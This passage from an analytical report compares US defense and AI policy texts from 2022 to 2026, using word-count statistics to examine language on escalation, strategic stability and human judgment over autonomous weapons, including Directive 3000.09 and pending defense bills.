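If a term occurred three times in the earlier set, a text of 2,400 words should contain it 0.6 times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model of chance, the probability of finding none is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, so a zero is more likely than not even if usage has not changed. If the term occurred 30 times in the earlier set, the expected number is 6 and the probability of a zero falls to e^(−6), or about 0.0025, which makes chance a poor explanation.

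This calculation treats the earlier rate as known, but three uses are too few to estimate it reliably. A variant avoids this problem by using the probability that all the uses would fall in the earlier texts if they were placed at random across all 14,400 words. That probability is (5/6)³, or about 0.58, for three uses and (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.004, for 30, which leads to the same conclusions.

The rule of three estimates the highest rate reasonably compatible with a zero. If a term doesn't occur in n words, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 2,400 words, that is 1.25 uses per 1,000 words, or 15 uses in the earlier set. Specialized phrases such as "strategic stability" could easily fall below that rate even in texts that discuss the subject seriously. Zeros in several later texts, with a larger total length, would be stronger evidence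 of change.

Here, the probability that a term is missing by chance means how often it would fail to appear if Hegseth and his staff wrote many memoranda with the same habits. The actual memorandum isn't a random sample, since they chose its words.

Words also cluster, which violates the Poisson assumption that each use is independent. Writers tend to repeat a subject's vocabulary while they discuss it and drop it when they move on. Three of the four uses of "speed" in the memorandum fall within a few lines. Long gaps are normal for a strongly clustered term, so the Poisson figure understates the chance of a zero count.

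The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra number, k, which gets smaller as clustering gets stronger. The probability of a zero becomes (1 + m/k)^(−k), where m is the expected number of uses. With m = 6 and k = 1, it is 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with 0.0025 under Poisson. The rule of three also weakens. With k = 1, a zero in 2,400 words is compatible with up to 19 expected uses instead of 3. Analysts can estimate k from how unevenly the term is spread over the earlier texts, although a handful of documents gives only a rough estimate. A simpler check is to count how many of the earlier documents contain the term. If all 30 uses came from a single chapter on nuclear weapons, the term's absence from a memorandum on buying software would be unsurprising.

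### Comparing two texts by log-odds

When a term occurs in both texts, analysts need a measure of how much its use differs. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed that simple measures can perform badly by comparing what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's put ordinary words such as "to" and "the" at the top of the lists, because small random differences in very common words outweigh large differences in rarer ones. Ratios gave too much weight to rare words instead. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a bigger gap than for forms of "baby".

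Their solution compares the odds of a word in each text, adds some prior information to steady the estimate and divides the result by its uncertainty. In a slightly simplified notation, the difference is:

d = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of times the term occurs in the two texts, and n₁ and n₂ are the texts' lengths in words. A is the size of an imaginary background text added to both sides, and a is the number of times the term occurs in it. Statisticians call this background a Dirichlet prior. It pulls both texts toward ordinary usage, so a few stray hits can't produce a dramatic result. The z-score then measures the difference against its approximate standard error:

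z = d / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is the conventional sign that a difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

Take "escalat*", with the memorandum as text 1, again rounded to 2,400 words. Let the earlier texts have three uses in 12,000 words, all about conflict. That number is invented for illustration. Let the background have 1,000 words and half a use of the term, so A = 1,000 and a = 0.5. With the memorandum's two raw hits, the sum is:

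d = ln(2.5/3,397.5) − ln(3.5/12,996.5) = −7.21 + 8.22 = 1.01

The standard error is √(1/2.5 + 1/3.5), or 0.83, so z is about 1.2. The memorandum appears to use the term more than the earlier texts did, but the difference is within the range of chance. After coders read the sentences and remove the two office uses, y₁ is 0, d becomes −0.60 and z is about −0.4, which reverses the direction of the result.

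If the earlier texts had 30 conflict uses instead of three, z would be about −1.94, just short of the usual threshold, even though a zero would be very unlikely under the Poisson test. The results differ because the zero's share of the uncertainty is 1/a, which depends only on the chosen background count, a. With a = 0.1 instead of 0.5, z would be only about −1.4. The standard error formula assumes that the real counts are much larger than the background count, which is never true of a zero. Log-odds are therefore better for ranking many words that appear in both sets of texts, and the zero tests are better for a single missing term. The formula also treats every use as independent, so clustering inflates its z-scores too.

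### Choosing terms before seeing the result

A significance test can mislead even when the formula is correct if the list of terms is biased. With 20 unrelated terms and no real change, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who reports only that term will seem to have found a real change. Monroe and colleagues made a related criticism of press articles that compare a few selected words from political speeches. A selected word may look significant on its own, but readers can't tell how many ordinary words differ just as much.

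Analysts can guard against cherry-picking by writing down the whole list of terms, including those for speed as well as caution, and reporting every result. Ranking the entire vocabulary also helps, because it can reveal words nobody thought to list. They should then test the procedure on texts where they expect little difference. When Monroe and his co-authors applied a stricter version of their method to senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, they found almost no partisan words, as expected. Comparing the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 can serve the same purpose here.

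The four phrases in this comparison were chosen with knowledge of the texts being compared. If "human judgment" was picked because it was missing from Hegseth's memorandum, its absence there isn't independent evidence of a decline. A fairer test would use the memorandum to choose the phrases and then count them in texts that played no part in the choice, such as NSPM-11 and the two National Defense Strategies.

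## Escalation and stability in the texts of 2022 to 2026

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, contains neither "escalation" nor "stability". The National Defense Strategy that Hegseth's department published in January 2026 uses both "de-escalation" and "strategic stability" in one sentence about China. The words therefore remained in general defense policy but were absent from the main AI texts. This difference may not be new, since the 2022 strategy discussed escalation at length, but mostly in connection with space, cyber and nuclear weapons.

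### The 2022 strategy and nuclear review

The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022) uses words beginning with "escalat" 17 times in roughly 9,000 words, including the Secretary's covering letter. None of them means passing a problem up to a superior. The loosest use concerns "gray zone" activities, the coercion that rivals carry out below the level of open war. "Stability" occurs ten times: five times in "strategic stability", once in "crisis stability", and four times to describe calm in a region such as the Taiwan Strait or the Middle East.

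The Pentagon published the Nuclear Posture Review in the same volume as the strategy, but the table lists the two separately, alongside the two main AI texts of 2026. Lengths and rates are approximate.

| Text | Words | "Escalat*", conflict sense | Per 1,000 words | "Stability" | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Strategy, 2022 | 9,000 | 17 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | 10,500 | 21 | 2.0 | 20 | 1.9 |
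| 2026 AI strategy | 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the nuclear review to the 2022 strategy would more than double the hits for "escalat*" but barely change the rate. The same is true of "strategic stability", which occurs seven times in the review. The review's higher rate for "stability" comes mainly from "crisis stability" and the word used alone.

Much of the strategy's concern with escalation was about technology. Under the heading "Complex Escalation Dynamics", it listed counterspace weapons, hypersonic weapons, advanced chemical and biological weapons, and new ways of delivering conventional and smaller nuclear weapons. It described the risk of inadvertent escalation as "particularly high" in cyber and space, where states lack clear norms and don't know one another's thresholds. For example, one side might disable a satellite to disrupt battlefield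 communications without realizing that its rival also uses that satellite to detect nuclear missiles. The rival could then mistake a limited attack for the start of a nuclear one.

AI comes up later in the same paragraph, in a sentence about something else. The drafters wrote that new applications of AI, autonomy and other technologies could change "kinetic conflict" and disrupt supply chains and logistics. They didn't say that AI complicates escalation, although they had an obvious place to do so. Readers can still reasonably include AI among the technologies that do, because the heading covers the whole paragraph and the earlier list isn't exhaustive.

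"Artificial intelligence" appears in only three other places in the strategy. One is about investment and another is about hiring. In the third, the department promises to bring its data, software and AI efforts together and "speed their delivery to the warfighter", so the Pentagon was already writing about speed in connection with AI in 2022. None of the four sentences contains "escalation" or "stability", though four sentences are a small sample.

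The strategy comes closest to the worry about machine-speed war in a passage on force planning. The department promised to improve "the speed and accuracy of detection and targeting", and in the next sentence to threaten the forces an enemy most depends on "while managing escalation". The caution about escalation is attached to the threat but not to the faster targeting, and neither sentence mentions AI.

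When the strategy appeared, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also saw managing escalation as key to it. He cited Russian and Chinese aggression and the unknown ways new technologies could complicate the paths to a wider war. His summary is fair, but "new technologies" covers far more than AI.

The nuclear review goes into more detail on how to keep a crisis stable. The United States loads each of its land-based missiles with a single warhead day to day, although some could carry more. Destroying one missile therefore eliminates only one warhead, which makes striking first less attractive. The review also argues against taking these missiles off alert, because in a crisis a rival might attack before the United States could put them back on alert, or might raise its own nuclear readiness to apply pressure.

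The review also warns that advances in cyber, space, air and undersea capabilities could open "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation". It calls for command networks that can survive an attack and for defenses that reduce the advantage of moving first. It never mentions artificial intelligence, though its requirement of human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons is relevant to AI. It does include "emerging technologies" among the subjects it proposes discussing with China, alongside crisis communications and "military de-confliction", meaning arrangements that keep forces from getting in each other's way.

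### The missing baseline

The table leaves out the 2022 Pathway, the 2023 adoption strategy, NSM-25 and the Political Declaration, so these counts can't show how often officials used the two words in AI texts before 2025.

The words "escalation" and "stability" were probably rare in the Pathway and the adoption strategy, given the purpose of each document. The Pathway was about applying ethics principles inside the Pentagon, and the adoption strategy was about getting data and AI into use, so neither needed to discuss at length how a rival government would react in a crisis. NSM-25 and the Political Declaration had more reason to address this, because Biden's memorandum covered national security as a whole and the declaration was meant for foreign governments. These are inferences from purpose, and a count of the words could prove them wrong.

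The absence of these words from the 2026 AI strategy and NSPM-11 would be surprising only if earlier AI texts had used them at least about 0.64 times per 1,000 words. The two documents total about 4,700 words, and by the rule of three, finding no uses in that much text is compatible with a true rate of up to that level. This threshold is a third of the rate for "escalat*" in the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which has two headed passages on escalation. It would be higher still if uses of the words were concentrated in a few passages.

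The change looks much bigger with the 2022 strategy itself as the baseline, but that comparison shows only that the texts differ, not that officials changed how they write about AI. At the strategy's rate, the two AI texts would contain about nine uses of "escalat*" in the conflict sense, and finding none would be very unlikely by chance. However, the strategy is a general document with sections on Russia, China and nuclear deterrence, while the AI texts are instructions on buying and using software.

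### Races and adversaries in the AI texts since 2025

The White House described AI as a contest before the Pentagon wrote its 2026 AI strategy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as putting the United States in a "race to achieve global dominance". Hegseth took up that theme six months later in his memorandum, which contains "race" five times in the Department of War's published copy, once in the phrase "the AI arms race".

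That phrase bears directly on the arms-race side of strategic stability. The 2022 nuclear review mentions arms races three times, each time as something to prevent or avoid. Hegseth took an arms race as given, citing it to explain why the Pentagon needs systems whose parts it can replace quickly, and told his department how to win it.

The two texts do contrast, but they concern different technologies. The nuclear review covers warheads and missiles, which governments can count and sometimes limit by treaty. Software is harder to count or inspect, so an official could favor limits on nuclear weapons and still think an AI race unavoidable. A similar contrast between two AI texts would be stronger evidence of a change in attitude.

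In his memorandum, Hegseth wrote about opponents mainly as people to outpace. He wanted the United States to extend its lead over "our adversaries" and to release software updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He didn't discuss what a rival might do if it saw that it was falling behind, although fear of being overtaken is a standard explanation for arms races and early attacks. He mentioned diplomacy only in citing the title of a part of the AI Action Plan, in a sentence about using allies' capabilities and insights.

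NSPM-11 has a similar gap, since its public text doesn't order talks with rivals. The White House tells the Director of National Intelligence to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies and partners. It also tells agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners". Here "deconflict" means keeping the agencies' dealings with companies from clashing, whereas the 2022 nuclear review used a form of the word for keeping US and Chinese forces apart.

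The memorandum addresses some of the causes of unintended escalation. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from "unintentional performance degradation", technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. It also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A missile-warning system with both capabilities would be less likely to raise a false alarm. But both concern one's own system, and escalation also depends on what the other side sees and how it responds.

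Commentators disagree about how cautious NSPM-11 is. Klare, writing in the Arms Control Association's magazine, sees it and the executive order of 2 June as a turn toward caution, and stresses testing, flaws in AI models and overreliance on contractors. An article in Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum as a shift toward speed that keeps human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. Both readings have support in the text, and they partly concern different provisions. Neither identifies a provision about escalation, so if caution did return in June 2026, it was about whether systems work and who controls them.

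### De-escalation in the dealings with China

Hegseth used the conflict sense two months before he signed the AI strategy. In November 2025, after he met China's defense minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, he said that the two militaries would set up channels "to de-conflict and de-escalate any issues that arise". *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025), from the Belarusian news site Charter 97, relays his remarks from CNN. The strategy he signed in January uses "escalate" only in the office sense, so his personal vocabulary can't explain the difference.

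Pentagon officials repeated the language at talks with China on 15 and 16 December 2025. According to the Department of War, Deputy Assistant Secretary Smith supported more communication between the two militaries to promote "strategic stability as well as crisis deconfliction and de-escalation". The National Defense Strategy, released on 23 January 2026, two weeks after the AI strategy, uses almost the same wording. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* quotes its call for more contact between the two militaries to serve "strategic stability with Beijing" along with deconfliction and de-escalation.

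The repetition suggests that officials copied an agreed formula. A draft of the strategy was reportedly circulating by late September, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, so the December wording may have come from it. The two passages are therefore better treated as one policy choice than as two independent signs of concern. They still show that the department was willing to commit to strategic stability in a formal strategy in the same month that it left the phrase out of its AI strategy.

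Other texts from the period use related language but may not express the same concern. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), recent editions of the Pentagon's report on China's military had emphasized the looming challenge of China's buildup, but the December 2025 edition highlighted Trump's efforts to stabilize relations. Stable relations can make war less likely, but they aren't the same as strategic stability. The report also noted China's "massive nuclear expansion" and its lack of interest in arms control talks, both of which are bad for strategic stability. *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* (2026), delivered at an event marking the Chinese military's 99th anniversary, called the military relationship "stronger than it has been in years".

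The word "de-escalation," which Hegseth used, doesn't appear in the 2022 strategy or nuclear review. Officials then usually wrote of "managing" escalation, which includes deciding in advance how far to go and which weapons to use. In the strategy, they promised to weigh "crisis stability and escalation risk" when exploring new ways to use force. De-escalation, as Hegseth used it, comes after something has already gone wrong. The newer wording associates caution with communication channels, while some of the 2022 wording made it part of military planning.

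That distinction matters for AI because a hotline doesn't affect how an automated system is designed. If software responds within seconds, leaders may not have time to use it. Communication can still help afterwards, when one government tries to persuade another that an attack was a malfunction. One quoted sentence can't show that the 2026 strategy dropped escalation from military planning. The subject could be covered elsewhere, including in a classified version.

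CSIS notes that published National Defense Strategies are unclassified summaries of longer documents, although it was unclear whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy existed. Its analysis also shows that homeland and hemispheric defense took up much more of the text than before, while the strategy left Europe largely to defend itself. When a strategy covers war with Russia in less detail, there are fewer places in it to discuss how such a war might spread. The strategy didn't mention Taiwan, so there was no place for the earlier line about peace and stability in the Taiwan Strait.

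Concern about escalation could also appear in other words. CSIS quotes a passage warning that the United States could be drawn into "simultaneous major wars across theaters", followed by a reference to a third world war. This describes escalation in scope, but a search for "escalat*" or "stability" would miss it. In the covering memorandum to its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the Department of War promised to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", which also implies some concern with avoiding an unwanted war.

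All this evidence of continuity concerns China. On Russia, CSIS describes a strategy in which Russia is a nuclear threat to the United States and a conventional threat for Europeans to manage. Recognizing a nuclear threat is compatible with seeking strategic stability but isn't the same as seeking it. The 2022 nuclear review was more explicit. It said extending limits on Russia's long-range nuclear forces contributed to strategic stability, and it offered to negotiate a replacement for the treaty that contained them.

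### Project Grant

The 2026 AI strategy comes closest to strategic language in its description of Project Grant, one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to show how fast the department can adopt AI. Hegseth listed the project under intelligence. It is meant to transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This is the strategy's only use of the word "deterrence".

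A posture is the way a military positions and prepares its forces. Bombers based near a rival may discourage an attack, but planners can only guess whether they do, because they can't observe an attack that didn't happen. "Dynamic pressure" probably means varying US actions, such as exercises or patrols, and watching how the rival reacts. AI could help analysts find patterns in those reactions and suggest what to do next. The published description is a single line, so this is an inference from its wording and its place among the intelligence projects.

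Such a system could make escalation more or less likely. A rival that can't tell an experiment from preparations for an attack may respond with pressure of its own. If the software then pushes harder, the two sides could drive each other toward a clash. But if the software detects early signs of alarm, leaders could ease off sooner than if they had to guess. The effect depends largely on how the project defines success. A rival pulling its forces back might count as a success, but a rival that puts them on alert could be either deterred or frightened.

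The 2022 strategy contained a similar idea, which it called "campaigning". The Pentagon planned a sequence of military activities to disrupt rivals' preparations and make them doubt their chances of success. The strategy added that the department would "carefully evaluate and manage escalation risks", and its passage on deterrence warned against "unknowingly driving competition to aggression". Project Grant's description has no such qualification.

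That omission isn't strong evidence by itself, because each of the seven projects gets only a line or two and none of the descriptions discusses how the project might go wrong. Hegseth gave the projects six months to produce a first demonstration, and their managers presumably work from longer plans, which could include a limit on escalation.

A government deters a rival by convincing it that an attack would fail or do the rival more harm than good. Efforts to do this can undermine stability, so deterrence is not a substitute for stability. For example, a new ability to find and destroy a rival's missiles might strengthen deterrence in peacetime but also give the rival a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

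### Loss, shift or old absence

The main evidence for a real loss of concern is the arms-race language and Project Grant. In 2022, officials put a warning about escalation next to their plans for pressuring rivals, and they treated arms races as something to avoid. In the 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth described pressure without that warning and treated an AI arms race as a fact. This is evidence of a different attitude toward competition in AI, but weaker evidence of a change in the Pentagon's attitude toward escalation in general, since his department still sought to limit escalation in dealings with China.

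The words "escalation" and "stability" seem to have stayed with the subject of China, and officials now attach them mostly to communication between the US and Chinese militaries. The counted texts don't show the concern moving from AI policy to diplomacy, because they don't show it in AI policy to begin with. In 2022 it was in the general strategy and the nuclear review, and in 2026 it was still in the general strategy. The formula about strategic stability and de-escalation doesn't mention AI either.

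The evidence so far suggests that critics can easily overstate the loss, because the words were probably never common in AI strategies. Even the 2022 strategy, with its emphasis on escalation, didn't mention AI and escalation in the same sentence. The weakness of this reading is that it lacks a baseline from NSM-25. If that memorandum turned out to discuss AI and escalation repeatedly, its replacement by NSPM-11 would be a real deletion, whatever the National Defense Strategies say about China. The two memoranda are close enough in purpose that even one clear instruction on escalation in Biden's, with no counterpart in Trump's, would matter more than the difference in how often the words appear.

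## Human judgment over the use of force

In the Biden years, officials wrote about escalation mainly in general strategies, which are not legally binding. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is more firmly established because it has been in a binding Pentagon directive, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Its absence from the AI texts of 2026 therefore matters less than how the Pentagon changes the directive, which Trump has ordered it to update.

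### What the directive requires

The phrase occurs five times in the 2023 text, each time about how a weapon works, how its users train, or both. The Department of Defense requires that weapons "allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment, so the requirement applies mainly to designers.

Several more concrete requirements support the phrase. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The services must also certify that they have trained their operators to exercise judgment.

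Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to find and strike tanks in a ten-kilometer square for two hours. The commander has judged that the square will hold few civilians throughout that time and that the software can distinguish tanks from tractors. Nobody approves each target. The directive treats the munition as an autonomous weapon because "tanks" are a general class of target, not a specific group selected by an operator. Unless an earlier approval covered it, the weapon would need a senior review, and the reviewers would have to decide whether the commander's decisions before launch involved enough judgment.

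The directive gives no figure for the maximum area, the maximum running time, or how fast a person must be able to step in. Its glossary defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reducing risk as far as possible.

This vagueness is reasonable in one respect, because no fixed rule would suit both a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles and planners who may have days to choose a bridge to destroy. Michael Horowitz told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Critics answer that a loose standard benefits the people it should restrain. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal. Another expert,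 Lushenko, pointed to the argument that engineers can build the checks into the weapon. If that counts, a programmer's choices months before a battle might pass as human judgment over the use of force.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that isn't a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters therefore appears to fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything the software suggests.

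### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The main sentence is almost identical in the two versions. The differences are in the definitions, the exemptions and the review.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Weapons "shall" allow appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, with "will" |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by "a human operator" | The same, with "an operator" |
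| Review before development | Policy chief, acquisition chief, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Policy chief, research chief, Vice Chairman |
| Review before fielding | The same three officials | Policy chief, acquisition chief, Vice Chairman |
| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Human-supervised defense of crewed bases and vehicles, with no people as targets | Operator-supervised defense against equipment only; now also covers uncrewed vehicles |
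| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary, in urgent need, but not of the legal review | Deputy Secretary, in urgent need, with no exception stated |

The drafters removed "human" before "operator" and replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised", so the word "human" appears less often. The meaning stayed the same, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The research chief is a new reviewer only because the Pentagon had meanwhile split its old acquisition office in two.

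Two of the other deletions have less effect than they appear to. A drone built to choose new targets after losing contact falls outside the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would generally need the senior review. The waiver clause no longer makes an exception for legal reviews, but a separate paragraph still requires them, and the waiver doesn't cover that paragraph. The wider exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles does loosen the rules, because those weapons no longer need the senior review.

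Before formal development, the three reviewers check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon and its users' training have been shown to allow human judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Sending a prototype into combat counts as fielding, but tests and exercises don't.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. This could become hard to judge for AI, because developers may retrain a model every few weeks. Each update might be small while the total change over a year is large, and the directive doesn't specify when to assess the updates together.

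Any one of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need," but the directive doesn't define that term or say when a waiver expires. Under a waiver, weapons must still allow human judgment, but three senior officials no longer review whether they do. Congress has taken an interest in this weak point. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act.

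### Why this isn't "human in the loop"

With a human in the loop, a system waits for a person to act before each attack. With a human on the loop, it proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The directive doesn't use these terms or rule out any of the three arrangements. Its operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and some of them are exempt from the senior review.

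Pentagon officials nevertheless describe the policy in the stricter language. One official, speaking to NOTUS, cited the directive as proof that an operator has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomy. The directive doesn't guarantee this, and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that don't need an operator once activated.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon. In that sense, the loitering munition that searches for tanks for two hours also has a human in the loop. The same statement limited the assurance to "critical operational decisions" and did not define which decisions are critical. "In the loop" could therefore be a weaker commitment than "appropriate levels of human judgment," even if an analyst counted it as stronger.

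### The phrase after 2025

Neither the 2026 AI strategy nor NSPM-11 contains the phrase "human judgment over the use of force", although in NSPM-11 Trump faulted competitors for lacking "appropriate human oversight". Oversight can mean watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong, which is a smaller role than deciding what it should attack. Trump also wanted agencies to deploy AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal points out that he didn't specify who would oversee it.

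This absence is weak evidence of a change in policy. Hegseth's strategy is mostly about adopting AI across the department, and a rule about weapons was already in another document. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that rule within 90 days. An official who orders an update has little reason to repeat the old wording, even if he wants to keep it.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no new version had become public by early December, although Pentagon work on autonomous weapons continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets dates for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The article doesn't mention a revised directive.

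The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have written it but not released it. Either way, Congress should learn of any change to the directive, because the fiscal 2024 defense act requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of making one. Until a new text appears, it would be wrong to list the phrase as deleted or confirmed.

When it does appear, readers will learn little from counting how often it uses "human judgment." Officials could keep all five uses and let one person approve a weapon instead of three, or extend old approvals to retrained software. They could also reword the phrase and keep every test. Changes to definitions also need careful reading, since the definitions determine which weapons get a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating them and considers the lack of agreement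 on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The joint targeting doctrine covers more than the directive because it sets out how military staffs choose targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the April 2026 revision has a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and future ones as systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

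An "action" could mean sending a drone back for a second look, adding a building to a target list, or firing a missile. If it means firing, the directive already permits something close to this arrangement in operator-supervised weapons, so the new chapter doesn't contradict the 2023 standard. But the chapter suggests that the arrangement, which the directive exempts from senior review only for a few defensive uses, could become normal in targeting generally.

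Monitoring a machine that starts strikes is also a different job from starting them, because the officer has to find a reason to stop a strike rather than a reason to start one. With hundreds of actions an hour, the officer may have only seconds to judge each one, and may come to trust a system that has usually been right.

The 2026 doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply any. An appendix adds that automation can't replace human thinking, and the doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. These cautions appear alongside passages that forecast less human involvement.

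A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. On the day Bloomberg published its report in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, promised a network of AI agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Hegseth left the phrase "human judgment" out of his AI strategy, but his senior staff still used it.

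The official described current systems and the chapter is about the future, so the reply doesn't refute the report. The chapter also doesn't prove that Hegseth's team departed from the Biden administration's approach. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a "multi-year process", so some of the drafting may have begun under Biden. The unreleased September 2024 edition would help show whether it did.

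### From policy into law

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump ordered the update (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise "human judgement". He warned about any update that "significantly reduces safeguards". Some press accounts omit that condition and report him as claiming that the update would increase the danger to civilians.

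Gallego's main argument is that a rival could weaken the American strategic position without attacking it directly, by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians. The host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego put six questions to Hegseth, about friendly fire, foreign manipulation, civilian protection and whether allies receive briefings. He did not ask what "appropriate" means. He wanted answers by 26 June and had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

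The Senate Armed Services Committee went further by putting the phrase into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the bill would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive's main standard only requires weapons to allow such judgment. The bill would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", wording that appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). A commander can be held responsible for an attack that a machine chose, so requiring human responsibility doesn't ensure human judgment.

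Accounts of the bill differ on whether it explains the standard. NOTUS found that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. Liang describes a list of features meant to elaborate on it: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that restore manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Both are right, because the bill lists features a weapon must have but sets no minimum for what a person must know or decide before force is used. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar the use of AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels" of human judgment, so the scope of the ban would depend on the word "appropriate", which the bill doesn't define.

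The bill would write the directive's review process into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not relax it. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so they weren't trying to slow the technology down. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) notes that they also call for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". The committee's Republican majority accepted the Democrats' human-judgment language before the Pentagon's critics had seen any revised directive.

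The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). Kelly, Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin voted against it, although all three had introduced their own bills on autonomous weapons or military AI. Their votes don't show that they opposed the human-judgment text, because the bill also authorized $1.15 trillion of spending and covered hundreds of other subjects.

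The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide, but it covers software that the directive does not. It calls for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the choice of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

In mid-November 2026 Congress had not yet negotiated and passed a joint version of the bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies the total defense budget and the prospect of renewed military action against Iran as the hardest disputes, so the AI text could be delayed for reasons unrelated to AI. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again, though probably from a better position. Democrats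 won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the human-judgment language, is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 did promise a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Informing covers what comes before the order, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile or a flock of birds, and executing covers the steps from the order to the launch. Later texts kept different parts of this promise.

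| Date | Text | Where people must stay in control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Biden-era policy; binds nobody in law |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Sentence gone by November 2023 |
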